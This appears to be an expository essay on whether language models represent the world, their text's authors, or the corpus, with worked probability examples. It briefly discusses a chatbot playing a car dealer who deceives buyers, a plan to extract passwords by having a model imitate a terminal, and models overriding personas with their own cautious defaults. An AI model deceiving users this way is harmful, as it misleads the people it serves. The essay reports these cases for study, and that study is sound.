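# Do Language Models Model the World or the Process That Produced Their Text?

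## The two things a text predictor might model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train these programs on very large collections of writing, mostly from the web. The writers saw only part of the world, and some of them were mistaken, trying to sell something, or making things up.

Researchers disagree about what a language model learns to represent from its training text. It might represent the things the text is about, such as a drug, a city or a position on a chessboard. It might represent the writers and their documents, including who is writing, what they believe and want, and what kind of text it is. It might do both, or only track which words tend to follow which.

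### How a language model learns from text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the course notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a class on language processing, the long word "undoubtedly" is a single token because it is common enough. A playful spelling like "beeaaaach" is split into several tokens.

Training consists of repeatedly predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The training program then computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.82 if that token was "all" and about 2.53 if it was "that". The program adjusts the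 model's internal settings slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process. One public web corpus described in the textbook has 156 billion tokens.

The training loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. When the corpus contains a false sentence, a model achieves the lowest loss on it by giving the false word a high probability.

A base model has had only this training. Post-training is everything that comes after it: training on demonstrations of good answers, on human preferences between answers, and on tasks that a computer can check. The chatbots people use have had both. Results from a base model are therefore the most direct evidence of what prediction alone produces, since results from a chatbot also reflect post-training.

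As a model processes text, it computes many numbers, called activations, which researchers examine for signs of what the model represents. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the method's popularity to studies that looked for grammatical categories or sentence length. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

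For that reason, researchers also intervene on the activations, changing them and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes reading and intervening together as a strictly stronger test than either alone.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) recounts how Radford and colleagues trained a small model in 2017 on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of the model's 4,096 internal units predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote favorable or unfavorable reviews, respectively.

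### From the world to the page

Several steps lead to a written sentence about a drug. The drug has certain effects, and someone forms a belief about them, which may be wrong. That person has some reason to write, chooses a kind of document with its own conventions, and writes the sentence. Andreas formalizes the middle of this chain, in which a person's beliefs and desires give rise to an intention to communicate, and that intention gives rise to an utterance, the only part of the chain that appears in the model's training data.

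The process that produces training data continues after the author has finished writing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares training data to the output of a camera pointed at the world. The "camera" includes how information gets onto the internet, how developers scrape and filter it, and how they split it into tokens.

The world state is the actual state of whatever a text is about, regardless of what its author says. The text-generating process is everything that affects how people write about that state: authors, their beliefs and aims, the kind of document, and the conventions of discourse. Both are latent variables, meaning that they help predict the text but aren't written in it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives a speaker's intent and tone as examples, since they influence a sentence but can't be observed directly in its words.

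With w for the world state and a for the author (as shorthand for the whole text-generating process), the probability of a text is a sum over everything that could have led to it:

p(text) = Σ_w Σ_a p(w) · p(a | w) · p(text | a, w)

The first factor is the probability of a given state of the world, w. The second is the probability that, in such a world, an author with these beliefs and aims writes this kind of document. It depends on w because facts influence who writes. For example, a drug that fails its trials may never be advertised. The third is the probability that this author, in that world, produces exactly these words. Often w adds little to the third factor, because the facts have already shaped the author's beliefs, which this factor takes as given. It adds more when hardly anyone comes between the facts and the text, as in a weather station's automatic log.

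Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, use a sum of this form and illustrate it with two sentences from a poem in which a legendary Viking recalls swinging swords long ago. Every possible speaker contributes a term to the total, which is large for the Viking and very small for a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. In their version, though, w stands for what the speaker believes. A sincere speaker with false beliefs fits their assumptions, so they are summing over something closer to a set of minds than to a set of worlds.

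The same reasoning applies one token at a time. The text so far makes some worlds and some authors more probable than others, and an ideal predictor averages its forecasts over all of them, weighted by those probabilities. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, distinguishes this average from the full process that produced the particular text, which also depends on the actual facts, beliefs and goals. The two can differ, for example, when a paid promotion opens exactly as a news report would. A predictor that treats it as a news report may make the best possible forecast for texts with that opening and still be wrong about this text.

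Some facts about the world have no effect on the text. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if they give the same next-token probabilities after any preceding text. No amount of training on text could teach a model to tell such states apart.

### One drug in three documents

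A new painkiller might appear in an encyclopedia entry, an advertisement and a novel. Each contains the words "for back pain, the drug is", and the next word is either "effective" or "useless". The figures below are illustrative, on the assumption that the drug has an even chance of working and that all three documents would exist whether or not it does.

| Document | Chance of "effective" if the drug works | Chance of "effective" if it does not | Average of the two | Chance that the drug works, given that the word was "effective" |
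|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Advertisement | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Novel | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

A model that represented only the drug would give the same forecast in all three documents. For a useless drug, it would assign "effective" a low probability and have a high loss on the advertisement, where the copywriter uses that word 95% of the time whether or not the drug works. A model that represented only the author and the kind of document would do well on advertisements, but on encyclopedia entries it could do no better than assign "effective" a probability of 0.50 for every drug, for an average loss of 0.69. Learning from other texts whether the drug works would reduce that loss to 0.33, but it would not reduce the loss on advertisements.

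The last column shows the reverse inference, from the word to the drug. The word "effective" gives strong evidence about the drug when an encyclopedist writes it, almost none when a novelist gives it to a character, and none when the copywriter uses it. So to learn about the drug from one document and use that knowledge in another, a predictor needs some grasp of who wrote the first. Modeling the author competes with modeling the world in some predictions, but it also helps the predictor learn about the world.

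The mix of documents in the training data affects what a model writes. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on novels as well. About half of the text from the Wikipedia version read like the work of a "gentleman scientist" and the rest like a database of popular culture. The version with novels produced a wide variety of voices. These results describe the models' output and don't show what either version represents internally.

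### Authors are part of the world

The two targets are hard to separate because authors live in the world and their states of mind are facts about it. Andreas presents the unit that tracked whether a review was positive as evidence that a model represents what an author intends to communicate. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the same unit as its worked example of a world model. The unit qualifies because the paper defines the world in question as the one where people wrote and collected the reviews, "including writers and their emotions". Dalla Riva's states of the world similarly include cultural and informational states as well as physical ones.

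The experiment is the same and only the label differs, so nobody is making a mistake. But we learn little from a claim that a model "has a world model" until we know what its author counts as the world. Under the terms above, the unit tracks the text-generating process, because it follows the reviewer's attitude. The world state would be the quality of the trousers. Attitude and quality usually go together, since people tend to complain about bad trousers, but we could separate them by looking at reviews by people who were paid to praise a product that fell apart.

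In some texts the distinction disappears. When a diarist writes about being unhappy, the diarist's state of mind is both the subject of the text and part of the process that produced it, so a model that represents one also represents the other.

A single network may also hold both, and nothing in the formula favors one over the other. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that good prediction requires both factual knowledge and models of people. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation has to reflect what David wants, what Linda doesn't know, and what the implied author of such a story would do with them. It also has to reflect how references and promotions work, which is knowledge about the world.

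### Patterns in the text alone

A model might also predict well without representing either the world or the author. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Its predictions would be perfect, but it would be odd to say it had a model of the game.

No such table could cover all written language. A subtler version of the worry concerns word statistics. Li and colleagues note that counts of which words occur near each other already roughly capture some real relationships, such as the one between a country and its capital. If a probe finds geography in a model's activations, it may therefore be detecting a pattern from those counts rather than anything the model inferred about places.

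Jurafsky and Martin remark that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with male pronouns. That association could reflect a fact about the world, namely how many professors are men. It could also reflect what writers assume about professors, rightly or wrongly, or the model may have learned only a habit of wording. The prediction is the same in each case, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

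### What would tell them apart

One remaining question is what observations could distinguish the two accounts. Ordinary text does little to distinguish them, because people usually write what they believe and are roughly right about everyday matters, so the facts, the beliefs and the wording all agree. The useful cases are those where these differ: an author who is sincerely wrong, a liar, a character in a novel, or a true statement in words that usually accompany false ones. If an internal signal tracks the facts in all of these cases, that is evidence that the model represents the state of the world. If the signal changes with what the writer believes or is trying to convey, it represents part of the process that produced the text. If it stops working when the wording is unfamiliar, it was probably tracking the wording.

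The distinction also affects whether it makes sense to say a model has beliefs. Andreas argues that when people with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything, and that beliefs exist only for the individual authors it is modeling at the moment. Marks and colleagues likewise find it risky to ascribe beliefs to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the characters in its output. This fits the simulator view, which holds that a base model is a general rule for continuing text that can produce many characters without being any of them.

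The encyclopedia row in the table gives some reason to doubt that every belief in the system belongs to one character or another. Writers who disagree about one drug still share many facts, and a single internal record of those facts would lower the loss on all of their documents. If a network kept such a record and used it regardless of who seemed to be writing, that view would be harder to defend.

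## The competing accounts: world, authors or corpus

Most writers on this question hold one of three views. On the world account, a model that predicts text well must represent the facts the text is about. On the authors account, it represents the people who wrote the text, and it represents facts mainly as things those people believed. On the corpus account, it represents the texts and the patterns in them.

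### The world behind the text

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known statement of the world account in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether a system that only learns to predict what people write could ever do better than people. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

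The argument has three premises. First, training pushes a model to predict text with as little error as possible. Second, the text has regularities because the world behind it has regularities. Third, there is far too much text to memorize, so the model has to compress it, and the most compact description of the regularities is a description of their causes. The conclusion is that a good enough predictor represents those causes.

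The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar case in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by comparing models with brains. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better, and in doing so builds a model of the world that includes things like tigers. The analogy is incomplete because light from a tiger reaches the eye directly, while a sentence about a tiger comes from a writer, who might be mistaken.

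Sutskever's next sentences also support this view. He asks what it is about people that creates their behavior, and answers that it is their thoughts, feelings and ideas. So the reality behind a token is first of all an author. The text reflects the rest of the world only so far as the author noticed it, believed it and chose to write it down.

In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes imagines giving a model the description of an expensive experiment that nobody has run and asking for the results. If such a text were in the training data, somebody would have made the results up, so the best prediction is whatever people would invent. On a simple version of the world account, a perfect predictor would instead produce the real results. The same objection applies to a plan Barnes describes, in which people hoped to break into a computer by having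 a model imitate its terminal and then reading off the passwords. Barnes recommends thinking more about what exactly is in the training data and less about simulating the world accurately.

This reply weakens the third premise but doesn't remove it. Storing a shared fact once still takes less space than storing it separately for each kind of author, so the compression argument supports the view that the model keeps some record of the facts, at least where most writers agree and are right.

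*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) defends a more cautious version. It treats language as a sensor for the world and distinguishes the space of texts from the space of states the texts describe. It argues that traditional language models learn relationships within the space of texts, and that recovering the states takes a method designed for that purpose. It also predicts that any world model derived from text will be better on abstract relations and causes than on exact quantities or perceptual detail. That seems plausible, since people often write that a glass fell and broke but seldom write how fast it was moving.

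### The authors behind the text

Andreas's theory centers on authors. Most single documents are roughly coherent because one person wrote them, even though the corpus as a whole contradicts itself, so the best clue to the rest of a document is what sort of person is writing it. Andreas claims that current models, when predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who wrote the text so far, and of other people in it. Andreas also claims that these representations affect the output in the way that a writer's state of mind affects what the writer says.

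One of Andreas's examples is a text that sets out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. A model can't continue it well from knowledge of rutabagas alone, because it has to predict what else a person with that belief would believe, even though the belief is false and very rare in the training data.

Andreas's definitions of belief and desire are undemanding. A belief is a part of an agent's internal state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is a part that carries no information about those observations but a lot about what the agent will do. He says that models have beliefs and goals in some contexts, but only in the sense that a robot's planning software has them.

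Andreas cites a small model trained on a made-up encyclopedia whose writers disagree, and a 2022 study by Lin, Hilton and Evans, who wrote questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model in the 2022 study gave truthful answers about 38% of the time. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither of these prompts contained any information about the test questions. This suggests that the model had true answers available and that the apparent author affected whether it gave them. However, 42% of its answers were still untruthful with the Professor Smith prompt.

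Another of Andreas's cases is harder to classify. Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied models that read text adventures and simple laboratory protocols. From the activations, they could predict the properties of objects in the text with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied those properties. After they edited the activations so that a full beaker became an empty one, the model never gave instructions to pour it out. Andreas presents this as evidence that models represent beliefs, but a defender of the world account could equally say that the model represents the beaker. The results fit both interpretations as long as the narrator is right about the beaker.

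Andreas's claims are about what models sometimes do. In one example, a narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and a 2022 version of GPT-3 continues the sentence by saying she always made it for them as a child, a contradiction that no author with coherent beliefs would write.

### The rule and its characters

The simulator view adds a distinction between the model and the characters in its output. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) credits it to a 2022 forum essay on simulators by the pseudonymous writer janus.

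To generate text with a base model, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Defenders of the simulator view compare the model to the laws of physics, and the text to a situation that develops under those laws. The same laws govern a student who fails an algebra exam and one who passes, so a failure is evidence about the student rather than the laws. Likewise, a wrong answer may reflect the character that the prompt set up, and a different prompt may get the right answer from the same network.

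The argument for this view is based on how language models are trained. The corpus was written by people with incompatible goals, so no single set of goals would predict it. Training also scores each prediction only against existing text, not on the prediction's effects, so it doesn't favor a network that steers the text toward some outcome of its own.

The view covers more than authors, because the same rule also has to continue datelines and weather tables, where the next token depends on the year or the season. On this view, the network may contain a detailed model of the world, but it does not itself have the goals and beliefs that appear in the text.

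Shanahan and colleagues describe the same idea as role play. In the simplest kind of chatbot, the model continues a hidden script that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample conversation. Unlike an actor, who usually knows the part in advance, the model maintains many possible characters at once, weighted by how well they fit the text so far, and the conversation narrows them down.

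They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so no single object can have been fixed at the start. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan applies the same point to the chatbot's character, arguing that it is never a single well-defined role during a conversation.

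The game shows that the chatbot does not commit to one object, but it reveals little about what is inside the network. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a network explicitly represents its possible characters. They note in a footnote that a chatbot could easily keep to one object by writing it down in hidden notes.

Their treatment of falsehood is more useful for testing the account. They describe three ways in which a chatbot might say something false:

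- It may simply make something up, in which case its answers will vary widely when the user regenerates them.
- It may play an honest character on the basis of wrong information. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final might consistently name France as the champions.
- It may play a deceiver, such as a car dealer who lies about a car's age to one buyer and about its mileage to another, depending on what each buyer already knows. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the lie.

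Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it is "role-play all the way down" and that the simulator has no beliefs of its own, but their examples fit this conclusion badly. They place the wrong information in the network's weights, where it could affect every honest character the model plays. The dealer can tailor his deception to each buyer only if something in the network keeps the car's true age and mileage available, whatever he is saying. Even if we don't call this record a belief, it doesn't belong to any one speaker, and the world account requires little more.

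There is also evidence that models bring their own tendencies to the characters they play. *ANIMASK* (2026) turned books and scripts into 40 simulated stories in which six models played the characters. At 3,846 decision points, it compared the character's choice with the one the same model made without the persona. In three quarters of cases, the persona would have accepted the model's default choice. When the two differed, the model cautiously held back where the persona would have pressed on. The stories also drifted from the originals in the same direction, becoming flatter and cooler.

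These results don't refute the role-play account as Shanahan and colleagues stated it, because they limited it to base models and warned that further training might break down the distinction between simulator and character. The models' caution may well come from such training, but it still suggests that "all the way down" is too strong for models that have been through it.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "simulate". *Heads or Tails* (2025) proposes a formal definition in which a simulation involves a referent (the thing to simulate), a simulator, an observer and a simulacrum (the likeness that appears to the observer). The definition relies on causal models, which describe how changing one thing changes others. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one if following a change through the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating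 the change first and following it through the simple model. Whether a simulation succeeds depends partly on the observer, so two people can disagree about whether a language model simulates something while agreeing about everything in its activations.

### Prediction is not quite simulation

Critics of the simulator view object that a model never runs one particular simulation, because its forecast averages over all the possible sources of the text. Take a text about the painkiller whose opening has a 60% chance of coming from an encyclopedia entry and a 40% chance of coming from an advertisement. With the average rates from the earlier table, the best forecast for "effective" is

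0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68.

Neither writer uses the word at that rate, so the forecast doesn't simulate either of them. If the program then randomly picks "effective", the probability that the text is an advertisement rises to 0.38 / 0.68, or about 56%, and later tokens will reflect that. Shanahan and colleagues already allow for this with their weighted set of characters, so the objection is mostly to imprecise wording.

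A more serious problem is that good prediction doesn't guarantee good generation, because a model is trained to continue text from the corpus but generates by continuing its own output. If a model gives a 1% probability at every step to a symbol that never appears in the corpus, its loss rises by only 0.01 per token, but the symbol has about a 99.996% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 1,000 generated tokens. Nothing in the training data constrains what the model writes after that symbol. A perfect predictor would avoid this because its output would follow the corpus distribution, but real models are imperfect.

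Barnes likewise expects errors to accumulate in long generated texts. More capable models may also detect that they are continuing machine-written text, and might start to imitate older models whose writing is in their training data. So the characters in a long generated story are rather weak evidence about what the network learned from prediction. Activations on human-written text are better evidence, because training prepared the network for that kind of text.

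In the comments on Barnes's essay, a defender of the simulator view replies that the view adds something to the statement that models predict tokens. Because the tokens come from many different agents, we should expect a model's behavior to change when the context makes a different agent likely.

### Predicting more than the author knows

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting people can take more ability than the people have. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "8,051, 83, 97". The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them. To predict what follows 8,051, a predictor has to factor it, which becomes extremely hard when the numbers are large. His other examples include the results sections of scientific papers and human errors, since working out which mistake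 someone will make is a different task from making it.

The primes and the results sections support different conclusions. The writer of the list knew both primes before typing the product, so the predictor needs more skill than the writer but no facts that the writer lacked. With a results section, the researchers didn't know the outcome until they ran the experiment, so even a full understanding of their minds beforehand wouldn't reveal it. To predict it better than they could, a model would have to represent what they were studying. Barnes's objection doesn't apply either, because people actually ran and reported these experiments. For text of this kind, the world account regains much of the support it lost to the authors account.

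Yudkowsky goes further and calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected in the comments that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done, and that predicting text as well as a typical person is much easier than predicting it almost perfectly. A later reviewer complained that Yudkowsky's title is about what the models are, while his argument is only about what they are trained to do. The reviewer also said that Yudkowsky retreats in the comments to the claim that human ability isn't enough to solve the task.

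That narrower claim is right. The loss keeps falling as predictions improve, even past the human level. But an incentive to factor numbers doesn't give a network the ability to factor them, as Yudkowsky grants when the numbers are products of large primes. We still have to examine a network to find out what it learned, because the argument only covers what training favors.

### The corpus itself

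Bender and Koller stated the classic objection to the other two accounts in 2020. *From LLM to LDM* (Lakel, 2025) summarizes their thesis as the claim that systems that learn only from text manipulate the form of language without access to its meaning, and so can't understand it. The phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Bender and others, became the slogan for this position. The thesis is about understanding, and less directly about representation. A network could still learn from text alone which drugs work, as in the painkiller example.

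Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, reaches a similar conclusion but argues from how transformers compute. Transformers are the type of neural network used in nearly all large language models. Klein asks whether models succeed because they model human linguistic abilities or because they model the collection of text those abilities produced.

The answer depends on format, which is how a system organizes information, as opposed to what the information is about. A set has no order and a list has a single order, while a tree or a graph has more structure than a list. Klein calls these formats sublinear, linear and supralinear. The argument is then:

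1. Human language use relies on supralinear formats. Klein takes this from cognitive science, including Noam Chomsky's work on syntax.
2. Transformers support linear formats at best.
3. So transformers neither use nor model the human abilities, which leaves the corpus as the thing they model.

Klein supports the second step with a property called substring invariance. A transformer of the usual kind computes a set of numbers for each token, using only that token and earlier ones. Its computations for the opening words of a sentence are therefore the same whatever follows. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". The word "fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, but only the later words show which. A grammatical parser would connect those words to "fish" and label it accordingly, but a transformer can't go back and change the numbers it computed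 for that word.

Building on work by Liu and colleagues (2022), Klein suggests that a transformer instead works out the sequence of states of an automaton that could produce texts like those in the corpus. An automaton is an abstract machine that reads symbols one by one and moves from state to state. There are often shortcuts for working out its states. Suppose a machine enters state A when it reads a 0 and state B when it reads a 1. Running it on 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 steps, but a parallel computer can replace every 0 with A and every 1 with B in a single step.

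Klein doesn't think this belittles the models. Existing texts guide new ones so strongly that language is a kind of "discourse machine", which people and transformers have learned to operate in different ways. Klein compares this to butterflies and hummingbirds, which both have long tongues because of the shape of flowers. The success of language models is evidence about the corpus, just as the similar tongues are evidence about the flowers.

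Klein admits that the case for the second step is "not an entirely knockdown argument". A transformer could build a tree if each later position carried complete information about the structure so far, though Klein sees no obvious way for this to happen. Klein calls the automaton proposal speculative, and the examples come from OpenAI's first GPT model. Klein is also not entirely happy with the draft but stands by the general argument, according to a note at the start of the paper.

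The admission about trees weakens the argument more than Klein acknowledges. Each position holds hundreds of numbers, so the position for "rod" could record that "fish" was a verb without changing anything at "fish". Similarly, the end of a sentence can't change what a human listener's brain did two seconds earlier. Klein also points out that any automaton's sequence of states has substring invariance. Some automata have unlimited memory and can parse nested sentences, so the property can't rule out tree structures.

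The third step fails for a different reason. One system can model another without sharing its format, as a weather program models a storm. Klein accepts that language models represent the world and that transformers must represent facts about language, and disputes only how they organize the information. Even if the argument succeeded, a transformer could still record which drugs work or what the writer believes. Klein's automaton would need something similar, because if the next word depends on who is writing, the automaton has to be in different states for different writers to produce the right words.

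Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak in defining language as the totality of everything people say and write, with frequency of use as its main principle. On this definition, a model that has learned the relations among words has learned language, and it is a mistake to demand access to the world as well. To use "justice" correctly, the model needs only the word's connections to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of others. Mańczak himself, however, held that a few words can't get their meaning from other words. We also can't learn from a definition of language whether a network tracks facts as well.

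Lakel prefers the name "large discourse models". According to Lakel, three kinds of regularity shape every document: regularities in the world the writer has experienced, in the writer's mind, and in discourse, such as genres and rules about who may say what. The models work only with discourse and reach the world and the mind through documents. Yet Lakel says all three leave identifiable traces in a text. A good enough predictor could use those traces to infer the facts and the author, which would make Lakel's position hard to distinguish from the other two accounts.

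Developers train and specialize some Italian models on translated and synthetic text. Nissim (2026), in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, asks whether the results are models of Italian at all. Such a corpus also complicates the authors account, since a translated sentence may reflect a writer, a translator and a translation program.

### Predictions for the tests

In their cautious forms, the three accounts overlap a good deal. Sutskever's underlying reality includes people's thoughts, Andreas's authors have beliefs about a world, and Klein accepts that models represent things. The stronger versions disagree about what an internal signal tracks when the facts, the author's beliefs and the wording conflict. The table gives their predictions, which are inferred from the arguments, and few of these writers have committed to them. A network could also contain several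 kinds of representation, in which case different tests would favor different accounts.

| Test | World account | Authors account | Corpus account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models with a known data source | Activations reveal the hidden state of the source | Activations reveal which kind of author produced the sequence | Activations reveal little beyond recent tokens and their frequencies |
| Chess and Othello games | The network tracks the board | The network tracks the players' skill and style | The network tracks common sequences of moves and fails in unusual positions |
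| Places and dates in large models | Internal maps and timelines match the facts, even where many writers are wrong | Internal maps and timelines match what the likely author believes | Probes find nothing that counts of neighboring words don't already contain |
| Truth probes | The signal follows the facts | The signal follows what the speaker believes or wants to convey | The signal follows familiar wording and fails on new phrasing |
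| Playing a character with false beliefs | The signal stays the same | The signal changes with the character's beliefs | The signal changes with the character's vocabulary |
| Training on documents marked false or fictional | The claims don't affect answers elsewhere | The claims return when the prompt suggests that kind of author or document | The claims spread the more often they appear, whatever the label |
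| Before and after training an assistant | The record of facts stays largely the same | One character becomes the default and others remain available | Style and common phrases change most |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Representations of the facts become more accurate or affect the output more | Competent characters become more likely | Gains stay close to the format of the practice tasks |

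## What the prediction objective requires a model to keep

The world account depends on the claim that a good predictor has to keep a record of the facts behind its text. Several researchers have formalized versions of this claim, with theorems that identify which differences between possible worlds an ideal predictor must track. However, "world" in this work often includes the writers as well as the things they write about.

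### A definition that covers both targets

Li and colleagues define a world model by comparing two routes from the world to a simplified picture of it. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world, W, is a real living room, and the simplified picture, M, is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. A camera turns the room into data, and a network turns the data into motor commands, producing a set of activations, Z, partway through. One route goes straight from the room to the plan, as when a person measures the room with a tape. The other goes from the room to the camera data, through the network to Z, and from Z to the plan. If both routes always lead to the same point on the plan, Z contains a world model.

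In symbols, the observation function α turns the world into data, f₁ is the part of the network before Z, φ maps W directly to M, and g maps Z to M. The condition is

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

Both φ and g have to be simple. Otherwise we could choose any g and define M as whatever came out of it. A simple g is usually linear or reads off one unit. When nobody can describe W mathematically, Li and colleagues allow any φ that a person can understand. They also expect the two routes to agree only approximately in real networks.

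Their main example is the sentiment neuron, a unit in the Amazon review model that tracked whether a review was positive. Radford and colleagues first described it in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). The middle column below follows Li and colleagues' analysis, and the last column applies their definition to the products instead.

| Part of the definition | Writer's mood | Quality of the product |
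|---|---|---|
| World W | The world where people wrote and collected the reviews, including their emotions | The same world, including the products |
| Observation function α | Writing and collecting reviews | Writing and collecting reviews |
| Activations Z | The network's units | The network's units |
| Simplified picture M | How the writer feels | How good the product is |
| Direct map φ | A person labels the sentiment | A product tester gives a grade |
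| Map g from Z to M | Read the sentiment neuron | Read the sentiment neuron |

Both columns satisfy the definition, at least approximately, as long as people mostly like good products. The definition can distinguish a network that tracks mood or quality from one that tracks neither, but it can't show whether a unit tracks mood or quality.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read M directly from the data. It counts as emergent only if no simple function could read M from the network's output, which excludes a network trained to label sentiment, since it would obviously represent sentiment. It is causal if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way. The sentiment neuron is causal, although it doesn't determine the next character by itself. A 2019 study questioned how much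 the neuron contributes to prediction, but Li and colleagues consider the study's results unclear.

Showing that a network learned its world model is harder than it looks, because the network's input may already contain the same information. Suppose a physical system has n changing quantities and we record only one number from it at each moment. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings contain a smoothly distorted copy of the system's state. Finding such a copy inside a network trained on those readings therefore wouldn't show that the network built it. Text raises the same problem, since counting the favorable verdicts in a long document might reveal whether a drug works. One control is to replace the network's early layers with a random function and check whether a probe does equally well.

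### Which differences affect the loss

Dalla Riva asks what a model must keep to reach the lowest possible loss. The analysis starts with a finite list of world states, each with a prior probability. Each state determines the probabilities of the next token after any given text. An encoding sorts the states into groups, and the predictor knows only which group the true state belongs to. For example, an encoding might put the worlds where a painkiller works in one group and the worlds where it doesn't in another, or put them all together.

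The best forecast for a group is the average of its members' forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Dalla Riva proves that the average loss of these forecasts splits exactly into two parts:

loss = H(Y | C, W) + Σₓ πₓ · JSₓ

Here Y is the next token, C is the text before it, and πₓ is the probability of group x. The term H(Y | C, W) is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the next token given both the preceding text and the true state of the world. This uncertainty remains no matter what the encoding keeps, because writers can describe the same facts in different ways. JSₓ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence within group x, averaged over the contexts in the training text. It measures how far the members' forecasts are from the group's average and is zero when they all agree.

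The excess is therefore zero exactly when all the states in each group lead to the same forecasts in every training context. An optimal model has to separate any two states whose forecasts differ in at least one of those contexts. It can merge states with the same forecasts without adding any excess, and Dalla Riva shows that the simplest encoding with zero excess makes every such merge.

A model may merge two states if its training text never reflects the difference between them, even if people could easily describe that difference in words. Dalla Riva also proves that prompting can't separate states that a model with fixed weights has merged, meaning that it responds to them identically after every possible prompt. Post-training can separate them, because it changes the weights and can add tasks that reward the missing distinction.

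Dalla Riva checked these results with a small transformer and with exact calculations on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. In the exact calculations, the excess loss matched the formula. The trained models had a higher loss on Italian and Finnish, which they had not seen, than on English, French and German. Their loss was higher still on the undeciphered Voynich manuscript.

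The "world states" in these experiments are languages. Whether a book is in French or German is a fact about the document, so it belongs to the process that produced the text rather than to anything the book describes. The theorem applies to both kinds of state because it only requires that the states affect the text.

### Two authors and one drug

An example can show the difference between modeling the world and modeling the process that produced the text. Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of working. 70% of the people who write about it are careful and reach the right verdict 95% of the time. The other 30% are promotional and always say it works.

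If the drug works, a random author says it works with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 = 0.965. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.335. Before we know anything about the drug, the probability is the average of the two, 0.65.

Now one author writes that the drug works. The chance that it does rises from 0.50 to

0.5 × 0.965 / 0.65 = 0.74,

and the chance that this author is promotional rises from 0.30 to

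0.3 / 0.65 = 0.46.

A second author, working independently, then writes about the same drug. The best forecast that this author will also say it works is

0.74 × 0.965 + 0.26 × 0.335 = 0.80.

A predictor that ignored the fact that both authors were writing about the same drug would stay at 0.65. Its loss on the second verdict would average 0.647 over many such pairs of documents, compared with 0.553 for the ideal predictor.

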